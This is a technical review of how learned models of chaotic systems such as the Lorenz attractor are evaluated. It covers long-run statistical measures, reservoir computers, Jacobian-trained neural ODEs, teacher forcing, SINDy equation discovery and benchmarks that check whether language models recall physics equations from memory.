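Nobody can predict where the Lorenz system will be in 100 units of time, but the fraction of time it spends in each region is the same for almost every starting state. Long-run measures compare the model with the true system on properties like this one.

The state-space divergence compares how often the two visit each region. The tester divides the state space into boxes and counts the fraction of time that the true trajectory (pₖ) and the rollout (qₖ) spend in box k. Then

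D_stsp = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ),

which is zero if the fractions agree everywhere. The result depends on the size of the boxes. Large boxes hide the fine structure of the attractor, while small ones are mostly empty, and the formula gives infinity if the model never enters a box that the true system visits, unless the program assigns empty boxes a small value. With 30 divisions per variable, the Lorenz system needs 27,000 boxes and a system with ten variables needs 590 trillion, so for larger systems researchers replace the boxes with a smooth density, built by placing a small bell curve at every point of the trajectory. The measure is also lopsided, because boxes that only the model visits add nothing to the sum. A model that spent a tenth of its time in places the true system never goes, and was otherwise perfect, would score only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105.

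The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. For a single variable,

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |P⁻¹(u) − Q⁻¹(u)| du,

where P⁻¹(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the true states lie, and Q⁻¹(u) is the same for the model. With several variables, a common shortcut projects both distributions onto many random directions and averages the results. The distance has the same units as the state, and it requires no boxes. If a model reproduced the attractor perfectly but shifted it by 0.1, the Wasserstein distance would be at most 0.1, whereas the state-space divergence with very small boxes could be enormous.

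The power-spectrum distance compares rhythms. A Fourier transform gives the share of each variable's variation at each frequency ω, f(ω) for the true series and g(ω) for the generated one, with each set of shares adding up to one. The Hellinger distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ √(f(ω)g(ω))),

and D_H is its average over the variables. It runs from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no frequency in common. Raw spectra are jagged, so researchers smooth them first. Durstewitz and colleagues warn that the amount of smoothing affects the score, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

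The Lyapunov spectrum lists one exponent for each dimension of the state space. To compute it, the tester needs the Jacobian at each step, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small change in the present state alters the next one. Multiplying the Jacobians J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ along a long trajectory gives the total stretching, and

λᵢ = lim (1/nΔt) ln σᵢ(Jₙ ⋯ J₂J₁) as n → ∞,

where σᵢ is the i-th largest factor by which the product stretches a small displacement. For the Lorenz system the exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. Nearby states separate along the wings at the rate 0.9, displacements along the direction of motion neither grow nor shrink on average, and displacements off the wings vanish very quickly. The three exponents must add up to −10 − 1 − 8/3 = −13.7, the rate at which the equations shrink any small volume of states.

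The fractal dimension describes the shape of the attractor. If covering the attractor takes N(ε) boxes of width ε, its box-counting dimension is the limit of ln N(ε)/ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. This equals 2 for a flat sheet and about 2.06 for the Lorenz attractor, whose wings consist of infinitely many closely packed layers. With measured data, one fits a straight line to ln N(ε) against ln(1/ε) over a middle range of box sizes, because noise dominates the smallest. The Kaplan–Yorke formula gives a closely related dimension from the Lyapunov exponents, which for the Lorenz system is 2 + 0.9/14.5 = 2.06.

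All these measures need long rollouts. Durstewitz and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on how slow the system is, after discarding the initial steps in which the model is still settling. They used 10,000 steps to compute D_stsp and D_H. The Lorenz experiments described below used 50,000 steps of 0.01 for the Wasserstein distance and 30,000 for the Lyapunov exponents. The Kaplan–Yorke dimension needs no more steps than the exponents do. Box counting needs enough points to fill the smallest boxes, so a finer resolution requires a longer rollout. A spectrum computed from a rollout of length T cannot separate frequencies closer together than about 1/T.

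### Reservoirs that forecast well and then leave the attractor

Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, trained two reservoir computers on the same 5,000 samples of Lorenz data, covering 100 units of time. Each had 300 nodes. They differed only in the strength of their internal connections, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, which was 1.2 in one and 1.45 in the other. Both gave correct short-term forecasts. After about seven time units, the forecast of the 1.2 reservoir diverged from the true trajectory but still looked like Lorenz motion. The 1.45 reservoir settled into a repeating loop.

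| | True system | Reservoir at 1.2 | Reservoir at 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Second exponent | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.1 |
| Third exponent | −14.6 | −10.5 | −9.9 |

The exponents confirm that the 1.45 reservoir was not chaotic. The researchers also plotted each peak of z against the next, a test Lorenz devised. For the true system, the points fall almost exactly on a single curve, so each peak practically determines the next. Over 1,000 units of time, the points from the 1.2 reservoir stayed on this curve, while those from the 1.45 reservoir left most of it empty.

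Even the successful reservoir had the wrong third exponent. Pathak and colleagues explain that a model can reproduce the visible shape of the attractor without reproducing the very fine layers within its wings, which are the main evidence in the data for this exponent's value. The error barely changes the dimension, since 2 + 0.90/10.5 is still 2.09.

Lu, Hunt and Ott (2018), in *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning*, explained why a reservoir can forecast well and still end up on the wrong attractor. They varied only the input strength of a 2,000-neuron reservoir, from 0.012 to 0.014. At both settings the forecast followed the true trajectory for about ten units of time, or nine Lyapunov times, which is roughly how long the true equations would follow it from an initial error of 0.001. At 0.014 the reservoir then continued with realistic Lorenz motion, but at 0.012 it drifted off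 the Lorenz attractor onto an orbit that alternated between two peak heights.

During training, the real Lorenz signal drives the reservoir. After a short time, the reservoir's 2,000 internal values depend only on the current Lorenz state, so they trace out a copy of the Lorenz attractor, a very thin set in a 2,000-dimensional space. In a rollout, the reservoir's own output replaces the real signal, which therefore no longer keeps the reservoir's state on that set. The long-run behaviour is right if the trained reservoir shrinks small displacements off the set, but if it amplifies them, the state eventually leaves the set, however good the forecast was at first.

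The transverse Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate of these displacements. Lu and colleagues computed it for a range of input strengths and found that it crossed zero at a strength of about 0.013. They then ran each reservoir for 800 time units and recorded an escape if its velocity differed from the one given by the Lorenz equations by more than a set amount. Escapes occurred at exactly the strengths where the exponent was positive. A positive exponent is hardest to detect when it is close to zero. With an exponent of 0.01, a displacement takes about 690 time units to grow a thousandfold, so a rollout of 100 time units would look fine.

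The training error is a poor guide to whether displacements from the copy of the attractor will shrink or grow, because all the training states lie on the copy or extremely close to it. Many output layers can give the same predictions there but respond differently to a displacement. Regularisation, a penalty on large output weights, made displacements more likely to shrink. Averaged over ten random reservoirs, the transverse exponent was negative for every input strength from 0.05 to 0.5 with the penalty, but higher and much more erratic without it.

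### An accurate vector field with the wrong statistics

A reservoir has hundreds or thousands of dimensions in which it can go wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, found a similar failure in neural ODEs whose state is just x, y and z. They trained the networks on 10,000 points from a simulated trajectory, spaced 0.01 apart in time, or more than a hundred loops around the attractor's wings. On 8,000 test points, the average relative error of the learned vector field was below 5%. But a long rollout from a random starting state produced an orbit unlike almost every orbit of the true system.

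The networks had learned from the ordinary squared error of the state one step ahead. In a second set of networks, the researchers added the error in the Jacobian:

loss = ‖Φ̂(x) − Φ(x)‖² + w‖DΦ̂(x) − DΦ(x)‖².

Φ is the true flow map over one step, DΦ is its Jacobian, hats mark the network's versions, and w is the weight on the derivatives. Both losses were tried on a plain network, a residual network (in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input) and a Fourier neural operator (which processes part of its input as frequencies). The table compares long true and generated trajectories by the Wasserstein distance between them, the distance between their sets of three Lyapunov exponents, and the distance between their average states.

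| Network | Loss | Wasserstein distance | Error in exponents | Error in average state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | States only | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Plain | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Residual | States only | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | States only | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

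A Wasserstein distance of 18.97 is very large for an attractor less than 50 units tall. Matching the Jacobian reduced the distance to 0.68 and improved every score for every architecture. The architecture also matters. The residual network trained on states alone had nearly the same Wasserstein distance as the Fourier network trained with the Jacobian, and a smaller error in the average state. Judged by its distribution, the residual network was a fairly good model, and only its Lyapunov exponents revealed a serious error.

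The error was almost entirely in the negative Lyapunov exponent. Training on states alone gave exponents of 0.87, 0.01 and −4.82, against true values of 0.90, 0 and −14.52. The model was therefore about as chaotic as the true system, but its states returned to the attractor far too slowly. Its exponents add up to −3.9 instead of −13.7. Training with the Jacobian in the loss gave 0.88, 0.00 and −14.54.

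The other systems in the study mostly followed the same pattern. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic wave equation that the researchers reduced to 127 variables, the best network trained on states alone got two of the first 64 exponents right to within 10%, while the best one trained with the Jacobian got more than half. For the three-equation Rössler system, the network trained on states alone had a largest exponent of 0.001 instead of 0.067, which practically eliminated the chaos. A four-variable system was a partial exception. The network trained on states alone came closer to the largest exponent of 4.00, with 4.14 against the Jacobian network's 4.38, but the Jacobian network was far more accurate on the two strongly negative exponents.

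### Why errors in the derivatives matter

A small error in a function's values can come with a large error in its slope. For example, a ripple that repeats every 0.01 units and changes the function's value by at most 0.001 can change its slope by up to 0.63. A network can therefore predict the next state very well and still get the Lyapunov exponents wrong, because they depend only on derivatives.

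The exponents from the Lorenz experiment show how little of this a one-step test detects. At the average true rate, a state 0.1 away from the wings is 0.086 away after one step of 0.01. In the model trained on states alone, it is 0.095 away. The usual loss barely registers this difference because it is less than 0.01 and most training points are much closer to the wings than 0.1. Over a full unit of time, however, the true system shrinks the displacement to half a millionth of its original size, while the model shrinks it only to about 0.8%. A model with such a weak pull towards the wings can move into regions where it has no training data.

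The attractor's thinness is probably part of the reason the networks learned the wrong rate, as it was for the reservoirs. It can't be the only reason, because Park and colleagues report that the long-run statistics were still wrong when the training data included states on their way to the attractor.

They use shadowing theory to explain why the Jacobian helps. An approximate orbit of a chaotic system soon diverges from the true orbit with the same starting state. But under certain conditions, another true orbit with a slightly different start stays close to the approximate one throughout. One can find it by making a small correction to each state of the approximate orbit. Errors die out forwards in time in directions where the system contracts, and backwards in time in directions where it expands. To keep the corrections from building up, one therefore computes them from the past in the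 contracting directions and from the future in the expanding ones.

Park and colleagues prove that if a model's errors in the state and the Jacobian are small at every step of its own orbit, some true orbit shadows the model's orbit, meaning that it stays close to it. If that true orbit is also typical, visiting each region as often as almost all other orbits do, the model has nearly the right long-run distribution. Textbook versions of shadowing need only small errors in the state, as long as the approximate orbit stays near the attractor, and accurate derivatives help to keep it there. The 8,000 test points could not establish that the theorem applies, because they came from a true orbit and the theorem requires small errors along the model's own orbit.

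The proof requires the shadowing orbit to be typical, which is a substantial condition. One example is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Almost every starting number gives an orbit that spreads evenly over the interval. But a computer that stores 50 binary digits moves them one place to the left at each step, so the orbit reaches exactly 0 within 50 steps and stays there. Its long-run distribution is completely wrong even though every step is correct. Park and colleagues found a comparable failure for a distorted tent-shaped map of one variable. The network trained with the Jacobian reproduced the map fairly accurately, but its exponent was 0.50 instead of 0.32. The proof also assumes that the system expands and contracts at uniform rates. The Lorenz system does not, so the theorem does not cover it and the evidence for Lorenz is experimental.

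### Recordings do not contain the Jacobian

An obvious objection is that only a simulation supplies the true Jacobian. Park and colleagues could differentiate the Lorenz equations because they had them. Someone with a recording has only states. One can try to estimate derivatives by comparing neighbouring states and what followed them, but on the Lorenz attractor nearly all neighbours lie along the same wing, so the recording contains almost no direct evidence about displacements off it, and noise would swamp what little there is. (A later section covers a proof that, under certain assumptions, exact data from the Lorenz attractor determine the equations.)

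The comparison was also unequal, because at each of the 10,000 points the Jacobian adds nine numbers to the three that describe the next state. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about what the ordinary loss leaves undetermined, but it doesn't provide a method for learning an unknown system. Training on Jacobians could help someone who already has a slow simulator and wants a fast copy of it, though the researchers say that Jacobians can take a lot of computation when there are many variables.

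### Training methods for long-run accuracy

A recording contains sequences of states, and training on longer rollouts extracts some derivative information from them. The network runs for k steps from a true state, and training reduces the average squared error over those steps. An error at one step changes the starting point of the next, so its later effect depends on the Jacobian. Park and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system. As k rose from 10 to 50, the negative exponent of the plain network moved from −5.5 to −9.9, with almost no change after 40. At k = 50, the Wasserstein distance was 1.42 for the plain network and 0.51 for the residual one. Both distances were much smaller than with one-step training, but larger than with Jacobian matching. Networks trained on longer rollouts also still produced atypical orbits from some random starting states.

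Training on much longer rollouts becomes unstable because the system is chaotic. Training adjusts a network using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. For an error late in a rollout, the gradient contains the same product of Jacobians that defines the Lyapunov exponents. In a model that correctly reproduces the Lorenz chaos, this product grows by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,000, over ten units of time. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023) stress in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* that a different architecture can't remove the problem, because a model without this growth would not be chaotic.

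One remedy, sparse teacher forcing, resets the model to the recorded state at regular intervals during training. Durstewitz and colleagues describe ln 2/λ as a good rule for the interval, which for the Lorenz system is 0.77 units. Generalised teacher forcing instead pulls the model slightly towards the data at every step. Before computing the next state, it replaces the model's state z by

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αẑ,

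where ẑ is the state inferred from the data and α lies between 0 and 1. Each Jacobian in the product acquires a factor of 1 − α. If σ is the largest stretching factor that any single Jacobian can have, α = 1 − 1/σ ensures that the product never explodes. Hess and colleagues found this value too cautious in practice and used smaller ones. To cancel just the average growth of the Lorenz system at steps of 0.01, an α of about 0.009 would be enough.

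With α = 0 the model runs freely, and with α = 1 it learns only to predict one step ahead. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) emphasises that, between these values, the forcing changes the model's own dynamics during training. The tester switches the forcing off for the rollout, so the model runs under conditions that were absent from training. The forcing should therefore be as weak as stable training allows.

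Almost every recent method does reasonably well on the Lorenz system, so it is too easy a test to show much difference between them. Hess and colleagues therefore put more weight on measured data, including a minute of brain activity recorded from 64 electrodes on one person's scalp. Each figure below is the median of 20 training runs.

| Model and training | Error 20 steps ahead | D_stsp | D_H |
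|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, generalised forcing | 0.55 | 2.1 | 0.11 |
| Same network, sparse forcing | 0.25 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Neural ODE | 0.55 | 20 | 0.47 |
| Reservoir computer | 0.59 | 14 | 0.54 |

The neural ODE forecast 20 steps ahead as accurately as the network with generalised forcing, but its state-space divergence was almost ten times as large. Sparse forcing gave the best short-term forecast of the four but a poor long-run result. Choosing the model with the lowest forecast error would have meant rejecting the only one in the table whose long rollouts resembled the recording. The comparison slightly favours generalised forcing, because the researchers tuned α by trial but set the interval for sparse forcing by rule. However, a version that chose α automatically did nearly as well, with a divergence of 2.4. SINDy diverged on these data; the next section describes its use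 on the Lorenz system.

Another approach is to include long-run statistics in the loss, and Durstewitz and colleagues review several such methods. Platt and co-workers penalise the difference between a reservoir's largest Lyapunov exponent or fractal dimension and the value estimated from the data. They found that using a single exponent could improve long-term forecasts considerably. Jiang and co-workers use a form of Wasserstein distance between summary statistics of the true and generated trajectories. Schiff and co-workers start the model from many recorded states, run it for several steps and compare the distribution of the results with that of the data. The two distributions should agree because the true dynamics leave the long-run distribution unchanged. All three methods also keep an ordinary forecast error in the loss.

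### Matching statistics from the wrong dynamics

The forecast error is necessary because a model can match the statistics without having learned the dynamics. Park and colleagues also trained a latent SDE, a generative model that combines a learned vector field with learned random noise. With 614,400 training points, it matched the distributions of x, y and z well, and its exponents of 0.84, 0.01 and −11.9 were fairly close to the true values. But the Lorenz equations contain no noise, and when the researchers removed the noise from the model, the largest exponent fell to −0.44. Nearby trajectories then converged, so the learned vector field did not reproduce the chaos on its own.

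A long Lorenz trajectory played backwards scores perfectly on all these measures of long-run behaviour without any training, even though it moves in exactly the wrong direction at every state. It contains the same states as the original, so the state-space divergence and the Wasserstein distance between the two are both zero, and the box-counting dimension is unchanged. D_H is also zero, because reversing a series changes only the phases in its Fourier transform, not the power at each frequency.

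A forecast test detects this immediately. After a short step h, the true state has moved by about hF(x) and the reversed one by −hF(x), so the error is twice that of a forecast that repeats the last value. The Lyapunov exponents would also reveal it, because reversing time changes their signs and order, giving 14.5, 0 and −0.9. A rollout of the reversed equations could not stay on the attractor, since they would magnify any displacement off it about two million times per unit of time, so only a stored recording or a model that replays one can imitate the attractor in this way.

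Measures that account for time order can detect the reversal without a forecast. In Lorenz's plot of successive peaks of z, each peak has practically one possible successor in the true system, but most have two in the reversed recording. The timing between variables also reveals the reversal. The equation dx/dt = 10(y − x) makes x follow y with a short delay, but in the reversed recording x comes first. D_H misses this difference in timing because it treats each variable separately.

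The stored recording, played forwards, would also pass these checks. To distinguish it from a learned rule, the tester has to start the model from a state well away from any in the recording, such as one far off the wings, and check whether it returns to the attractor along the right path.

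## Equations recovered from data: the double pendulum and the Lorenz system

A tester has to run a neural network from many different states to find out what rule it has learned. An explicit equation is easier to check, because a tester can read its terms and compare them with known physics. But programs that derive equations from data often return one that fits the data with the wrong terms. If a program recovered Lorenz's own three equations from a recording of the Lorenz system, there would be little left to test. The exception is a language model, because its training text may already have contained the equations.

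### SINDy step by step

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) in *Discovering governing equations from data*. The method assumes that the vector field is a sum of a few simple terms, and it looks for them in four steps.

1. Estimate the rates of change at every sample, usually from the differences between neighbouring samples.
2. Choose a library of candidate terms and compute the value of each term at every sample.
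3. Use least squares to find the coefficients with which the candidate terms best reproduce the rates.
4. Set all coefficients below a chosen threshold to zero, fit the remaining ones again, and repeat until the selection stops changing.

In matrix form, the third step solves Ẋ ≈ Θ(X)Ξ for the unknown coefficients Ξ. Each row of Ẋ holds the rates at one sample, and each column of Θ(X) holds the values of one candidate term.

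For the Lorenz system, a library of all terms up to second order has ten entries: 1, x, y, z, x², xy, xz, y², yz and z². Each of the three equations could contain any of them, so there are 30 coefficients to find, of which only seven are nonzero in the true equations.

| Candidate term | in dx/dt | in dy/dt | in dz/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −10 | 28 | 0 |
| y | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | −8/3 |
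| xy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| xz | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, x², y², z², yz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With imperfect data, least squares alone gives all 30 coefficients some nonzero value. The smallest true coefficient has size 1, so removing terms with coefficients smaller than 0.5 in size leaves exactly the right seven, as long as the errors stay well below 0.5. But a suitable threshold depends on the units. If someone recorded x, y and z in units a hundred times smaller, the coefficient of xz would be −0.01, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove that term.

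Brunton and colleagues made the search harder by including all terms up to fifth order, which gives 56 candidates per equation and 168 coefficients in all. SINDy found the right terms from 100 time units of data sampled every 0.001 units, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. It still found the right terms when they gave the rates of change random errors with a variance of 10. This test is milder than it seems because the states had no added errors.

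### What counts as recovery

A model can get the terms, the coefficients or the rollout right without getting the others right. In another experiment by Brunton and colleagues, on a system with a bifurcation, SINDy picked the right terms from noisy data, but its cubic coefficients were off by almost 8%.

A small average error in the coefficients can also be misleading. A common measure is

E_coef = ‖ξ_true − ξ_model‖ / ‖ξ_true‖,

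the length of the error divided by the length of the true list of coefficients. A Lorenz model that lacks the xz term and is otherwise perfect has an E_coef of only 3.2%, because the coefficient 28 dominates the total. However, the xz term keeps the motion bounded. Without it, x and y grow more than a hundred-thousandfold per unit of time.

A rollout of a chaotic system is judged by its long-run behaviour, which a model can reproduce with the wrong terms. Brunton and colleagues showed this with a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular rhythm. They reduced the flow to three variables, two for the oscillation (x and y) and one for the shift in the average flow (z). The accepted model contains the terms xz and yz, and z settles quickly to x² + y². After that, xz equals x³ + xy², so a quadratic term and a pair of cubic ones fit the data equally well. SINDy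 found the quadratic terms when the training data included the flow's approach to the attractor. When the researchers left out the approach, SINDy returned a model with cubic terms and no z. That model describes the settled rhythm correctly but not how the average flow shifts while the rhythm develops.

### Noise, missing terms and wrong coordinates

Estimating rates from differences amplifies noise. Suppose each reading of x is off by about 0.01 and the readings are 0.001 apart. A rate estimated from the samples on either side of a point then has a typical error of 0.01 × √2/0.002, or about 7. A long recording averages out much of this error. But noise in the states also distorts the library, and that distortion doesn't average out, because the square of a noisy reading is too large on average.

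Wider spacing reduces the noise in the rates but makes the differences a poorer approximation, which is why SINDy overfitted to the sampling step in the tests by Krishnapriyan and colleagues described earlier. On the Lorenz system, the same error creates false terms. With exact data spaced 0.01 apart, the simplest difference overestimates dx/dt by about 0.005 times the second derivative of x, which is 380x − 110y − 10xz. Least squares then returns roughly

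dx/dt = −8.2x + 9.5y − 0.05xz.

A threshold of 0.1 deletes the false third term, and refitting then brings the other two coefficients to within about 2% of their true values. However, the same threshold would also delete a real term with a coefficient that small.

*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) names two conditions for SINDy to succeed: the user must have measured the right state variables, and the library must be rich enough to express the vector field. A library of only polynomials fails the second condition for a pendulum, because the pendulum's equation contains sin θ. For swings of up to one radian, the best cubic approximation is 0.998θ − 0.158θ³, which is accurate to within about 0.001 and so is hard to distinguish from sin θ in that range. But the approximation returns to zero at 144 degrees, so the modelled pendulum balances there instead of upside down at 180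 degrees, and if it swings any further it accelerates without limit.

A larger library is less likely to lack a needed term, but it makes it easier for the search to choose the wrong ones. On a linear system with three variables, Brunton and colleagues recovered the right equations when the library included terms up to second or third order. When it included fourth- or fifth-order terms, the solution became ambiguous, because combinations of decaying exponentials can resemble other exponentials.

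The choice of coordinates affects how simple the equations are. If the instruments recorded x + y and x − y instead of x and y, the Lorenz equations would need 11 terms instead of seven. If they recorded only x, the equation for x alone would involve division by x, which no polynomial library contains. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) therefore searches for both together. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses measurements into a few variables from which it can reconstruct them, and SINDy looks for equations in those variables. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adapts this approach to noisy data.

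### Seventy chaotic systems

Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of SINDy on 70 chaotic systems in *Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos*. All 70 have polynomial equations of at most fourth order, and the library contained every polynomial term up to that order, so the researchers knew in advance that it included every true term. For each system, they simulated five training and five test trajectories of 1,000 points each, all starting on the attractor.

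With clean data, most versions regularly had coefficient errors below 1% and rate errors below 10%. Rollouts from new states slightly off the attractor usually settled into the right shape. The amount of chaos and the length of the true equations made little difference. Kaptanoglu and colleagues warn that rate errors can easily be low near the attractor even when the coefficients are wrong, because many small false terms can cancel there.

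Noise of 1% spoiled many of the models. At that noise level, only a few of the original algorithm's models had rate errors below 10%, and eight could not produce a single new trajectory that stayed bounded or remotely resembled the attractor.

The most effective remedy was the weak form of SINDy, which avoids derivatives of the data. It multiplies each equation by a smooth function φ(t) that is zero at both ends of a short stretch of time, and integrates over the stretch. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the data to φ:

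−∫ φ′(t) x(t) dt = Σₖ ξₖ ∫ φ(t) θₖ(t) dt,

where θₖ is the k-th candidate term and ξₖ its coefficient. The user knows φ exactly, so its derivative contains no noise. The weak form gave the most accurate coefficients even on clean data, probably because it also avoids the error of the difference formula.

The choice of systems may have flattered all the methods. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) argue in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that chaotic benchmarks hide a limitation, because chaotic trajectories often explore enough of the state space to determine the equations, while systems with conserved quantities leave them ambiguous unless one restricts the search. (The next section explains why.)

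### Conserved quantities from a double pendulum

Before SINDy, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) searched for such conserved quantities. They tracked the motion of real oscillators and pendulums, including a double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the end of the first and moves chaotically at high energies. They used genetic programming, which generates random formulas, keeps the ones that score best, and alters and recombines them over many generations. Their program looked for a formula whose value stays constant during the motion, as the energy does.

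Searching for formulas that stay constant is difficult because infinitely many do so for uninteresting reasons. For example, sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1 for any angle, whether or not a pendulum is involved. According to Physics World, Schmidt and Lipson saw separating meaningful from trivial relationships as the biggest problem in such a search.

They proposed a criterion in *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, the supplement to their *Science* paper. A useful formula should also predict how the variables change relative to each other. If f(x, y) is constant during the motion, then

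dx/dy = −(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x).

The score measures how closely the derivative calculated from the recording matches the one predicted by the formula. For an oscillator with position x and velocity v, the energy v²/2 + ω²x²/2 predicts dx/dv = −v/(ω²x), which is correct. The expression sin²θ + cos²θ has a derivative of zero everywhere, so it gives 0/0 instead of a prediction.

The researchers reported that the program had found energy laws and other laws of mechanics without any prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*. Their first objection concerns the published formula for systems with more than two variables, such as the double pendulum with its two angles and two angular velocities. That formula replaces the partial derivatives with

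δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy) and δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx).

The first expression equals the second multiplied by dx/dy, so their ratio is dx/dy whatever f is, and every formula gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on Schmidt and Lipson's own oscillator recording, where the published score was the same for every formula they tried.

A search with such a score could not have found anything, so the program must have used a different one. Hillar and Sommer think it probably compared ordinary partial derivatives, two variables at a time. For a position x and its velocity y, this amounts to requiring

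(∂f/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dt) = 0.

They point out that this follows from Hamilton's equations, and that with the opposite sign it can become Newton's second law. They conclude that physical laws were built into the score itself.

For a single pendulum this conclusion seems too strong. The left side is then df/dt, so the condition requires only that f be conserved. For a double pendulum, df/dt has four terms, and conservation requires only that their sum be zero. Requiring the two terms for one arm to cancel by themselves is an extra assumption, which Hamilton's equations justify if the variables are positions and momenta. Schmidt and Lipson used angular velocities instead, and the energy of a double pendulum doesn't satisfy the condition exactly in those variables. The reconstruction is therefore uncertain too. The proof that the published formula fails is solid, but the claim about hidden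 physics depends on a guess about the program. Hillar and Sommer had already posted the criticism in 2009, as *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal the same year.

Even a correct conserved quantity does not determine the motion by itself, since many different motions conserve the same energy. To predict the motion, a physicist has to recognise the formula as the energy and apply the equations of mechanics to it.

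### When a language model already knows the law

SINDy and genetic programming contain no information about pendulums beyond what their users build in, but a language model has been trained on physics textbooks. Given a table with columns named "angle" and "angular acceleration", it can write down the pendulum equation without using the numbers. That answer would pass every test in this section without showing whether the model can learn a rule from data.

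The standard test set for equation discovery takes its equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, so language models are likely to have memorised them. *LLM-SR* (2024) gave a language model a description of each problem and measured how well it predicted the equation. The model predicted these equations much better than newly invented ones, which suggests memorisation.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench* to make equations harder to recall. The first part has 111 problems that rearrange Feynman's equations to solve for a different variable, as one could rearrange the formula for a pendulum's period to give its length. The researchers discarded those that a language model could answer without data. The second part has 128 problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, which combine textbook terms with invented ones. For example, a chemical reaction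 rate might include the textbook term −kA² and the invented term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. The researchers used a language model to propose the terms and check that they were new in that context, and a numerical solver to check that the equations had solutions. Two experts then reviewed the results.

In a control experiment, language models received the descriptions without the data. The best model found the right form for 7.2% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the invented ones. With data, the best method found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the invented ones, the best scores ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. Another language model judged whether each answer had the right form, ignoring the values of constants, and it agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled cases.

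The methods fit the data well much more often than they found the right form of the equation. In materials science, one method came within 10% of the true value at every test point on 88% of the problems, but found the right form on only 20%. Shojaee and colleagues also tested the equations on inputs outside the training range, where all methods did worse. The methods that more often found the right form extrapolated better.

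The design reduces recall but does not rule it out. *A-SR* (2026) notes that a rearranged equation can keep recognisable pieces of the original, and that the problem description still gives hints.

### Results from 2026

By October 2026, the invented problems had become much easier to fit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, gave a small language model a set of numerical tools for analysing data and fitting formulas. The system came within 1% at every test point on 79.1% of the invented problems, which now numbered 129. Ignoring the worst 5% of points in each problem, as earlier studies did, raises the figure to 96.1%. Outside the training range, the system scored 85.3% on the stricter measure, which counts every point.

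Recall explains little of this, because the language model contributed little. Without tools, it solved none of the problems. A program that ran every tool once in a fixed order, with no language model, solved 77.5%. However, another language model had developed the tools by working through problems from this benchmark and adding any that were missing, so the scores may overstate how well the system would do on new equations. On a collection of Feynman problems kept out of this process, Li and colleagues report 63.8% with the language model and 62.1% without it, using a different measure of fit.

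Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) separated the contributions of search and prior knowledge more directly in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*. Like SINDy, their method starts from a fixed library, which contains powers, products, sines, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. It adds one term at a time and has no access to the names or meanings of the variables. They compared this library with terms proposed by a language model and with the two combined. The table gives the percentage of problems that passed each of three tests. "Fit" requires an error below 1% on more than 95% of test points. "Fit and extrapolation" requires a squared error below a hundred-millionth of the variance, both inside and outside the training range. "Right form" requires ten out of ten favourable verdicts from a language model judge.

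| Source of candidate terms | Fit | Fit and extrapolation | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 77.7 | 39.5 | 19.8 |
| Language model, real variable names | 49.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Language model, anonymous variables | 41.1 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| Fixed library and language model (real names) | 77.3 | 39.3 | 18.8 |
| Polynomials only | 27.5 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Polynomials and language model (real names) | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.1 |

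The language model did better when given real variable names, so it was using prior knowledge of the subject. Its suggestions helped a great deal when the library held only polynomials, but they didn't improve on the full library, which already contained the functions needed for most of the invented equations. A language model may therefore be most useful for SINDy's old problem of the missing term, where a user doesn't know which functions to include.

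Finding the right form remains difficult. *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) reports at most 12.7% on the invented problems, and *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single digits across the methods it compared on *LLM-SRBench*. Yao and colleagues report a higher figure, 19.8%, although the scoring rules differ. About twice as many of their equations passed the extrapolation test as the test of form. Strict judging probably explains some of that gap, because a single dissenting verdict counted as a failure. In other cases, the program may have found a different formula that gives almost the same results as the true one over the whole test range.

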